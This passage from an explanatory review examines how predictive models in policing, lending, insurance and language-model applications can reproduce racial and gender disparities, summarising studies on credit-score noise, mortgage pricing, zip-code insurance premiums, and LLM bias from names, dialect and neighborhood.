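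All of this evidence comes from simulations. In real policing, software replaces people who often worked from the same records. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software did not add bias, but both methods could have inherited the same bias.

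### When the label is accurate

Exclusion from housing and jobs → less wealth → more missed payments → an accurate label → loan refusals → less wealth

Missed loan payments are the clearest example of an outcome that a model can predict correctly while still passing on old disadvantages, although credit records have gaps.

Mayson argues that this follows from the nature of prediction. A forecaster finds patterns in the past and assumes they will continue. If an outcome was more common in one group, an accurate forecaster will predict it more often for that group. Deleting features or adjusting the scores can hide the difference, but doesn't change the conditions that produced it. Replacing the model with a judge or a loan officer doesn't solve the problem either, because people also predict from the past, and do so less transparently.

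Better data can narrow the disparity but can't remove it. In the earlier example of the two zip codes, recording savings narrowed the gap in approvals from 60 points to 50. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who would repay, 90% of A and 80% of B. That would still leave a gap of 10 points, which reflects a real difference in who can repay.

The example also shows a weakness in Mayson's comparison of prediction to a mirror. A mirror would have reflected the 10-point gap in repayment, but the model that had only zip codes turned it into a 60-point gap in approvals. An institution that blames its disparities on an unequal society should first have to show that its own crude data didn't enlarge them.

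When groups really differ, a model can't satisfy every reasonable standard of equality. Mayson illustrates this with two groups of ten people. Police will rearrest three people in one group and two in the other. A tool flags four people in the higher-risk group and two in the lower-risk group. Half of those flagged in each group are later rearrested, so the tool seems equally accurate for both, but it wrongly flags two of the seven people in the higher-risk group who won't be rearrested, compared with one of eight in the other.

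Forcing a model to predict equal rates across races can also do harm. In a study Mayson cites, Richard Berk adjusted juvenile data so that a model predicted violent rearrests at the same rate for Black and white juveniles. The model then missed 92% of white juveniles' violent rearrests and 98% of Black juveniles'. Mayson expects Black victims to suffer much of the harm from those errors, since most violence occurs within racial groups.

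Racial gaps in arrest data can reflect mismeasurement or real differences in crime, and each crime has to be examined separately to tell which. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often, so marijuana arrests are a bad label. For murder and robbery, the Black arrest rate in 2017 was about seven times the white rate. Mayson thinks real differences may explain part of the disparity in some crimes. Rates of gun homicide have been higher in Black communities, and the size of the gap varies by state, as one would expect if local conditions mattered. She argues that where no available data fairly represent serious crime, officials shouldn't predict it at all, or predict "any arrest" instead because the data are easier to get.

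### Answering risk with help

Mayson proposes that courts respond to most high-risk people with support, such as housing, training or treatment, and reserve detention for those who pose an acute danger. If a tool wrongly labeled someone high-risk, that person would then get help they didn't need instead of being jailed.

One federal court program in Philadelphia already works this way. It accepts people leaving prison only if a risk tool rates them a medium-to-high risk for violent crime, then helps them find work and housing, clear old arrests from their records and restore suspended driver's licenses. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the program. Mayson, who once volunteered there, presents it as a model. If participants chose to join, though, they may have been more motivated than the comparison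 group.

Police have often struggled to deliver the help that is supposed to come with warnings about future crime. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. Lum and Isaac report that he was on a list of about 400 people whom the department had forecast might be involved in violence. Mayson describes a related style of policing that is supposed to pair such warnings with social services, and cites early evidence from Chicago that the services never came.

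A bad label can also do harm in a tool meant to help people. The hospital tool was built to give sick people more care, but it passed over Black patients who were sicker than white patients it selected.

Lenders have less reason than courts or hospitals to offer help. A bank could offer a risky applicant a smaller loan or a savings plan, but refusing costs it almost nothing, so helping on a large scale would probably require public money.

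## What has been measured in lending and insurance?

*Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) reports credit scores, on a scale from 300 to 850, for a sample of about 500,000 North Carolina consumers in March 2010. The average was 690 overall, 648 in the zip codes where white people made up the smallest share of mortgage applicants, and 708 in those where they made up the largest. Gaps like this are easy to find in lending and insurance, but it is much harder to tell how much of a gap comes from a proxy, because people in the two sets of zip codes also differ in things that lenders may legitimately count, such as late payments.

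### Similar files, similar scores

The score in the North Carolina study, VantageScore 3.0, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a bill within two years. The company keeps the formula secret but publishes the categories of information behind the score, and address is not among them. Payment history counts for 40%, and the rest includes the age of a person's accounts, their balances and recent applications for credit.

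Sandy and colleagues, mostly consulting economists, approximated the secret scoring formula with a regression on similar information from credit files, which explained about 75% of the variation in scores. They then added the racial makeup of each person's zip code. Among people with similar files, living in a zip code that was 45.2% Black rather than 3.5% Black was associated with a score 9.2 points lower, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They found no comparable drop as the Hispanic share of a zip code rose.

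Nine points is small next to 60, though it could matter to someone just above a lender's cutoff. The nine points more likely come from some detail of the credit files that the imitation missed than from the address. The address probably has no effect, because it isn't among the published categories.

In a second test, Sandy and colleagues refitted their imitation of VantageScore using only 71 zip codes where at least 97% of mortgage applicants were white, then applied it to the zip codes with the most Black applicants. The average predicted score there was 658.7, compared with 658.9 from the original version. They conclude that the credit features are unlikely to be standing in for race, but the test would almost certainly have given this result whatever the formula's weights rely on. VantageScore applies one formula everywhere, so an imitation fitted to white zip codes will closely resemble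 one fitted to the whole state. Testing their conclusion would require refitting the weights to records of who defaulted.

The study is therefore decent evidence that people with similar files get similar scores, but it can't show whether the files are equally informative about everyone.

### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how accurately credit scores predict default, matching credit records for 50 million people to property deeds and marketing data. No one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. VantageScore 3.0 predicted default 7% to 9% less accurately for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others, as measured by AUC.

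Credit scores may be less accurate for some groups because lenders can't include race in a score, so one formula has to serve everyone and may fit the majority best. Another possible cause is that some people have thin files, with few loans or only a few years of history. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, including machine learning models with hundreds of features, but this barely narrowed the difference in accuracy. The contents of the files, including how thin they were, explained about half of the difference. Most of the remainder was among people with no record of default.

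Noisier scores can lower a group's approval rate even if its members are just as likely to repay as other applicants. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least half a standard deviation above average. In the first group, 80% of the variation in scores is real and the rest is noise. The lender therefore adjusts each score a little toward the average, as in the earlier formula for job candidates, and approves 29% of the group. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. If the second group's scores were that much noisier than the first's, only about 45% of their variation would be real, and the lender would approve 23% of the group. In markets where the cutoff is below the average, the extra noise would raise approvals instead.

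Blattner and Nelson estimate that noise in credit scores reduces minority approvals for US mortgages. In their simulation, making the scores equally precise across groups would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Almost half of the extra minority approvals would go to applicants whose rejection was a bad decision for the lender too. The simulation leaves out interest rates and assumes that risk and noise both follow bell curves. If its estimates are even roughly right, a large part of the approval gap does not come from proxies for race, and neither adding nor deleting a race column would do much about it. The problem also tends to sustain itself, because people who can't get a loan don't build the credit record that would help with their next application.

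### Mortgage prices at equal risk

When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a mortgage, it takes on the risk of default. In return, it charges the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers who match on both therefore pose about the same credit risk to the lender. If one pays a higher interest rate, default risk is not a good explanation.

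Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared borrowers of equal risk in this sense. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates on both these mortgages and FHA-insured ones. The differences were particularly clear in neighborhoods with many minority residents. They cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

The gap is modest for each borrower. In an earlier working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) put it at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on mortgages for buying a home, or about $200 in the first year of a $250,000 loan.

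On Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gaps in rates were no smaller at lenders that take applications online and rely on algorithms than at other lenders. On FHA loans, the online lenders had smaller gaps for mortgages made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 working paper's results on approvals are more favorable to algorithms. It estimates that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, but it found no discrimination in online lenders' rejections. Rejections are harder to interpret than prices because a lender may have refused someone for a reason missing from the data. The people who apply online may also be the ones who compare offers, which would lower their rates whether or not an algorithm set them.

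So there is some evidence that algorithms produce smaller gaps than loan officers, but it doesn't hold for every kind of loan.

Unlike a plain comparison of groups, this research largely rules out credit risk as the reason for the price gap, but it doesn't identify the variable responsible. Lenders could produce the same pattern by setting prices by neighborhood or by charging more wherever borrowers had few other offers. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one detail of an application at a time. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes one in which researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, 6,000 mortgage applications based on 1,000 real ones and found racial disparities in its decisions. But the applications stated each person's race, so the experiment tested the use of race itself rather than a proxy.

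### When a model gets more flexible

Lenders have been replacing simple statistical models with machine learning, which could widen racial gaps in two ways. The new model might pick up race through redundant encoding, or it might just fit the relationship between the features and default more closely. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects by predicting default on US mortgages with both kinds of model.

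"Predictably Unequal? The Effects of Machine Learning on Credit Markets" found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the use of machine learning to predict mortgage default. In a simulated mortgage market, machine learning made interest rates more unequal, mostly because it fit the data more closely.

A closer fit can do this without any information about race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debt, and their default rates are 2%, 3% and 10%. A model limited to a straight line will predict 1%, 5% and 9%. A more flexible model learns the true rates, which lowers the predicted risk for people with medium debt and raises it for everyone else. A group with many high-debt members will then pay more, and a group concentrated in the middle will pay less.

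This is the most direct estimate here of how much redundant encoding contributes to a gap in lending, and it accounts for the smaller part of that gap. The interest rates come from the simulated market, so the result is an estimate of what would happen if lenders switched models.

### A model that favored Black borrowers

Default rates are a poor test of whether a lender has favored one group, because they can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same standard to both. For example, a lender might predict risk perfectly and approve everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of about 3% and most in another have a risk of about 8%, the second group will have a higher default rate.

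Profit is a better test, because interest is supposed to compensate for risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied it to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019 with no human involvement. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the rate $\rho$ that satisfies

$$P = \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

where $P$ is the amount lent and $C_t$ is what borrowers repaid in period $t$. If the lender has priced risk correctly, this rate should be about the same for every group.

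Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men had paid too little and women too much. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so it hadn't planned this result.

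Coots and colleagues traced the differences partly to errors in predicting risk. The platform wouldn't release its risk scores, so they trained a model on the same features, without race or sex. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. If women default less often than men with the same features, a model without sex as an input gives both the same score, and women pay for some of the men's defaults. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, but lending law forbids lenders from using such a model.

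The audit covers one platform and only people who received loans, so it can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone. It also relies on race and sex inferred from names and addresses. The loans came due during the pandemic, so some prediction errors may reflect events that no model could have predicted in 2019. Even so, the audit is a useful counterexample to the assumption that a model that doesn't use race must work against Black borrowers.

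### A college's default rate

Until September 2017, Earnest, a private student lender, used the cohort default rate in its model for refinancing student loans. This federal figure measures how often borrowers from each college default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, and that they had worse approval rates and loan terms as a result. Earnest denied the allegations. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025).

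The cohort default rate is an unusually clear example of a group profile. An applicant with a good salary and a perfect payment record could lose points because other people from her college had defaulted. The rate might still predict repayment, since graduates of different colleges earn different amounts. If so, it contains legitimate information about repayment as well as information about race, and the settlement doesn't show how much of each.

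The document also doesn't state how many applicants lost points or how far their chances fell. Earnest may not have known, because the attorney general alleged that it never tested its models for disparate impact.

Earnest's staff allegedly chose the refinancing model's variables and weights by judgment, and the company allegedly designed a later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate refinancing decisions. This resembles the problem of labels copied from earlier decisions. When staff rejected an application by hand, they allegedly chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes omitted some of the educational variables, so an applicant rejected because of her college might have been given a different reason. The $2.5 million also settled these and other claims, including one about a rule that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, so it does not measure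 the harm from the cohort default rate alone.

### Why insurers price by address

Where people keep their cars affects the cost of insuring them. Heavy traffic leads to more collisions. Car thefts and hailstorms are more common in some places than others, and repair and hospital prices also vary by location. Home insurers likewise have to consider floods, wildfires and local building costs. An insurer that ignored location would overcharge people in safe areas and lose them to competitors. But because of the history of American neighborhoods, an address also carries information about race, so an insurer that raises the price in a zip code is responding to both risk and race.

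Insurers can easily hide racial discrimination behind decisions about location. In 1940 Travelers refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, saying he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem. Marshall concluded that such refusals were practically impossible to challenge in court. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* recounts this and a similar story about life insurance. In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking applicants for their race, MetLife began dividing cities into areas and applied stricter criteria in the minority ones. In 2002 it agreed to pay as much as $160 million to people who had bought its substandard policies.

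Claims data can help separate the two signals. If an address affects the price only through risk, the same driver should pay similar prices in two places with similar claim costs.

### Premiums compared with claims

In 2017, Consumer Reports and ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, compared car insurance quotes with the average amount that insurers in each zip code had paid out per car for liability claims, which cover injury and damage to other people. They collected the quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and changed only the zip code. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains the method.

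Only four states could supply the claims data. The table shows how much more each company charged in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in other zip codes with similar claims. It covers only riskier zip codes, those with claims of more than $250 per car ($200 in Illinois). The medians count every company equally, whatever its size.

| Area | Companies charging over 10% more | Median difference |
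|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | 21% |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 | 25% |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | 9% |
| California | 8 of 21 | 7% |
| Chicago only | 8 of 34 | 4% |

In safer zip codes, the gap persisted in Illinois but not in the other three states. In Chicago, for example, insurers paid out $172 per car each year in a mostly minority zip code that includes East Garfield Park, and $216 in a mostly white one in Lake View. But Geico Casualty quoted the teacher $409 in the first and $338 in the second.

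Most companies showed much smaller differences within Chicago than across Illinois. State Farm's main company, for example, charged 19% more in minority zip codes across the state but had almost no gap inside the city. Many insurers charged one price across Chicago, and ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* shows that this price was higher than in suburbs with similar risk. Much of the statewide gap may therefore be an extra charge for living in Chicago, which white residents also pay. But a 1972 Illinois law requires each insurer to charge the same for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago, so the small gap inside the city may result only from that law.

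Insurers and regulators disputed the findings. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, replied that insurers don't collect information about race or discriminate by it, which doesn't address a charge about zip codes. USAA's spokesman mentioned congestion and car theft. Congestion is a reasonable explanation, but theft isn't, because liability coverage doesn't pay for stolen cars.

California's insurance department had a better objection, which was that ProPublica used average claims across insurers, and a company's own customers in a zip code might cost more than the average. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. Using those losses widened the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. This suggests that the use of averages didn't exaggerate the gap at Allied, but other insurers could differ.

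Random variation in the claims is another possible weakness. A few bad accidents can make a safe zip code look risky. If minority zip codes have more accidents on average, a minority zip code with the same recorded claims as a white one probably has a higher true risk, because the best estimate for each lies between its own record and its group's average. Some of the apparent overcharging would then reflect real risk. ProPublica found that recorded claims explained only a small part of the variation in many companies' Illinois premiums. It took this as a sign that prices had little to do with risk, but random variation in the claims would also weaken the link between claims and premiums.

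Prices can also fail to match risk even when insurers have no information about race. California lets insurers pool a sparsely populated zip code, which has few claims, with neighboring ones. ProPublica found that companies often assigned these regions a lower risk than the state's data justified. Rural zip codes tend to be whiter, so part of the apparent overcharge in minority areas could be a discount in rural ones. Some insurers also charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, which resembles one explanation for the gap in mortgage rates.

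Earlier research had produced mixed results. A 2015 study by the Consumer Federation of America found premiums 70% higher in predominantly Black neighborhoods, but it did not adjust for claims. In 1998, researchers at the University of South Carolina compared Missouri premiums with losses by zip code and found no evidence of racial discrimination. They didn't look at individual companies, but this alone is unlikely to explain why ProPublica's result differed, since ProPublica found a gap at most Missouri companies. Prices may have changed between the two studies. A gap confined to the riskiest zip codes may also have been too diluted to show up in statewide figures.

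## What do language models infer from names, dialect and place?

An insurer that prices by zip code has chosen to do so, and an auditor can look for the zip code in its formula. When an employer pastes a résumé into a language model, nobody has decided which details should count. A language model is a program that predicts each next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by adjusting it to reduce

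$$-\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually came next. No column in this writing records anyone's race. But people mention names, dialects, schools and neighborhoods alongside jobs, crimes, incomes and opinions, and a model that picks up these links predicts the next word better.

A language model learns its associations with names, dialects and places from what people wrote, including fiction, news and stereotypes, whereas a credit model's weight on zip code comes from records of who defaulted. The language model's associations may have little to do with how members of a group work or repay loans. Developers usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which can weaken some of these associations or reverse their effect.

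### How much a model can tell

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice from imaginary users. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or sex: whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. They signaled the user's identity through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations by Black or white users, or a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

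They also asked the models to infer each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user as Black when the clue suggested the user was Black.

| Clue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

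Models rarely identified race from a single clue, but they can identify it from several together. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés that combined a name with affiliations and, for some groups, a language. Four models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, though some affiliations, such as membership in a society of Black engineers, made race nearly explicit. They recognized only 8% of the white versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

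A clue can also change the answer when the model doesn't identify the group. The third model in Tonneau and colleagues' study, OLMo2-7B, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black. Yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three, with average outcomes 4% to 8% higher or lower than for the same questions in standard English. The model was presumably responding to the wording itself, but Black users who write in the dialect get a different answer whether or not the model infers their race.

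When a model inferred a user's race, that inference predicted its advice better than the racial clue did. GPT-5.2's suggested salaries differed by about $1,239 between users it inferred were Black and users it inferred were white. They differed by $238 between users whose clues suggested they were Black and users whose clues suggested they were white, which could be due to chance.

### Why an audit of names can mislead

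Most audits of language models change one clue, usually a first name, and treat the result as the effect of race. This assumes that other clues to the same race would have the same effect. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each clue changed a model's answer to each question, compared with its answer when there was no clue. They then calculated the correlation between the changes from one clue and the changes from another, where 1 is a perfect match.

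Different lists of Black names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a match of about 0.99. Names and plain statements matched fairly well, at 0.84. Dialect matched the other clues less closely, averaging 0.49, so it changed the answers to different questions or changed them in different directions.

Answers to Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when race was signaled in the same way, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race when it was signaled in different ways. This suggests that the way race is signaled matters more than race itself, though the format may explain part of the difference. Every name appeared in an added line that began "User name is", and adding that line could shift the answers regardless of the name.

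The results on bias don't depend on those correlations. Tonneau and colleagues looked at nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, Black users got the higher outcome with at least one clue and white users did with another, and the difference was too large to be chance. The results for sex also reversed in eight of the nine. In 32% of cases, an audit that used one clue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than most clues showed. For the gap between men and women, the figure was 23%.

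Results from names rarely differed from the majority result, while results from dialect differed in six of the nine combinations. Names aren't necessarily the more accurate test, since the three name lists may make up most of that majority. The name tests mostly showed little or no racial gap, so an auditor who tested only names could clear a model that answers people differently when they write in African American English. The dialect test also has a weakness, because rewriting a question changes its formality and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic clues and reporting each result separately.

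### Dialect prejudice

African American English has its own consistent grammatical rules, such as using "be" for something that happens habitually. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in this dialect and in standard American English, and had them predict what the writer was like. One pair of texts was "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

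In three older families of models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five adjectives that Americans most associated with African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human ratings. When the question named African Americans, the adjectives these models linked most strongly to the group were all positive, but the adjectives they linked to the dialect were all negative.

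The 12 models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results.

Newer models still judge writers by their dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. When a text was in African American English, the models called its writer hireable 31 percentage points less often on average, and all 19 did so less often. On average, they also called the writer educated 69 points less often and the tone professional 77 points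 less often.

The question about tone partly measures whether the writing follows convention, so a gap there is less surprising than one in hireability. The test also used only 15 pairs of self-introductions, to which Törnberg had systematically added features of the dialect. The gaps are probably smaller for people who use only a few of these features, or who switch to standard English when applying for jobs.

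The same models favored minority applicants when the only clue was a name. They called people with Black names hireable 3 points more often than people with white names, and people with Arab names 8 points more often. The models still showed other stereotypes about names, though most were weak. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the difference averaged about one point and was statistically significant in only one model. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that outsiders can test most easily.

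Language models may show more dialect prejudice when they compare people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when a model rated both tweets together, as it might when ranking candidates, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. In other versions of Llama, side-by-side comparison didn't consistently widen the gap unless the prompt named the dialects.

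Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. This narrowed the gaps on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them.

### Résumés and the reversal of name bias

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a phone screen. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Only pairs that get different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, picked only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, which gives a gap in callback rates of

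$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points researchers found when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names.

| Model | Gap in callback rates | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points | White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 points | Black names |
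| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 points | Black names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 points | Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 points | Black names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 points | Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1 points | None that chance can't explain |

GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. Törnberg's results fit this explanation, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after such training. Their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5-turbo, so the study can't show that models of that period generally favored white applicants. It does show that a language model need not favor the same groups that past discrimination did. The newer models' errors still cause harm, because white applicants and men lose callbacks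 over their names.

The gaps may be larger in practice. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. But a model that favors women doesn't always favor Black applicants. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

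A model that favors women for interviews might still recommend paying them less. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, its estimates were $899 higher for the male versions.

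Some of this gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

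### Neighborhoods in loan and housing advice

The GPT-4 Turbo experiment described earlier stated each mortgage applicant's race. *Hidden in the Reasons* instead varied the neighborhood, using 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied. Each came from a census tract with a Black or Hispanic majority or a large Asian population. Four small open models judged each application as recorded, then again with the tract's details replaced by those of a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

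The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's denial rate was for the application from the minority tract. The second and third columns show this difference with prompts to ignore neighborhood demographics or to act as a fair lending examiner.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore demographics | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
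| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications as recorded and 34.0% of the same applications when the tract was changed to a white one. No instruction helped all four models, and a general instruction to follow the credit discrimination law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The researchers used the same prompt format for every model rather than each model's own, which may have weakened the instructions.

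Mistral's denial rates were nearly equal, but its reasons differed. Among New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% when the tract was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. An applicant can't correct or dispute that reason. The finance model cited credit history more often for many minority tracts, although the prompts contained no credit history.

These gaps may be larger than a lender would see. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents but left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The largest of the four has only 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and lenders are more likely to use bigger models.

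When people ask a language model for help finding a home, their race can influence which neighborhoods it suggests. Real estate agents break the law if they steer customers toward neighborhoods by race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York to buyers who were Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race.

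When Chicago buyers described the same family needs, both of those models sent Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, which often had lower incomes and higher poverty, and sent the other buyers mainly to the North Side. Adding a buyer's preferences to the prompt often increased the number of models that steered buyers. The models may have used race as a proxy for what a buyer meant by a good neighborhood.

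The pattern varied by city. In Houston, adding preferences led some models to steer Black buyers away from Black zip codes. With so many combinations of model, city and preference, a few of these results could be due to chance. All seven models are older versions, so the study is less useful as a guide to what today's models recommend than as evidence that an audit's results in one city may not hold in another.

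### How much weight does a neighborhood deserve?

The mortgage experiment counts any change in the decision as a disparity. But a neighborhood can help predict risk, as it does in car insurance. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compares the weight four models gave such fields with the weight the evidence justified.

The models had to decide which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main version, each patient had twelve numerical features. Eight always affected the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values differed between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how much these added to the risk. Each prompt included 80 other patients with their risk scores, from which the model could learn which features affected risk.

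Wu and Xiao then replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and left everything else alone. A model's reliance on the proxies is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i^{(1)} - c_i^{(0)}\right)$$

where $c_i^{(1)}$ and $c_i^{(0)}$ are how often the model chose patient $i$ with the first and second group's values, out of $n$ pairs. As a standard, they fitted an ordinary statistical model, a Bayesian linear regression, to the same 80 patients and measured its reliance in the same way.

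When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them averaged zero. The language models over-relied on them, by 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more and more predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. For each point the regression's reliance rose, the language models' reliance rose by only about 0.05 points on average, though a repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance went from 24 points to 21. This was now close to what the evidence warranted, but only because the warranted amount had risen, not because DeepSeek had learned from the evidence.

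Sonnet could also rely too little on predictive proxies. In a version without the 80 examples, the researchers replaced the proxies' medical names with names from neighborhoods and occupations, such as "community health index". Sonnet's reliance then fell 10 to 12 points below what the true risk formula required. It may have avoided using social information, or treated a higher health index as a sign of a healthier patient.

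Part of the over-reliance came from how the proxies were labeled. Wu and Xiao sorted the uninformative proxies into four categories and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Qwen's reliance was 27 points with the levels and 10 with the codes, while Sonnet's was 9 and about zero. A model that treats a higher level as greater need will favor whichever group has the higher levels, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Neighborhood deprivation scores and income bands are also ordered this way and often correlate with race.

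In a test on real hospital records, changing the patient's insurer and source of admission to values typical of the other race moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points. But when Wu and Xiao made the insurer moderately predictive and switched it from Blue Cross to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices moved by 40 points, although a change of only 10 was warranted.

The groups in the main experiment were arbitrary, so its results show a failure to weigh evidence rather than racial prejudice. That failure matters for the mortgage models too, because if a language model relies on neighborhood about equally no matter what neighborhood predicts, a lender can't assume that the model has found a real pattern in repayment.

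### Simulated people

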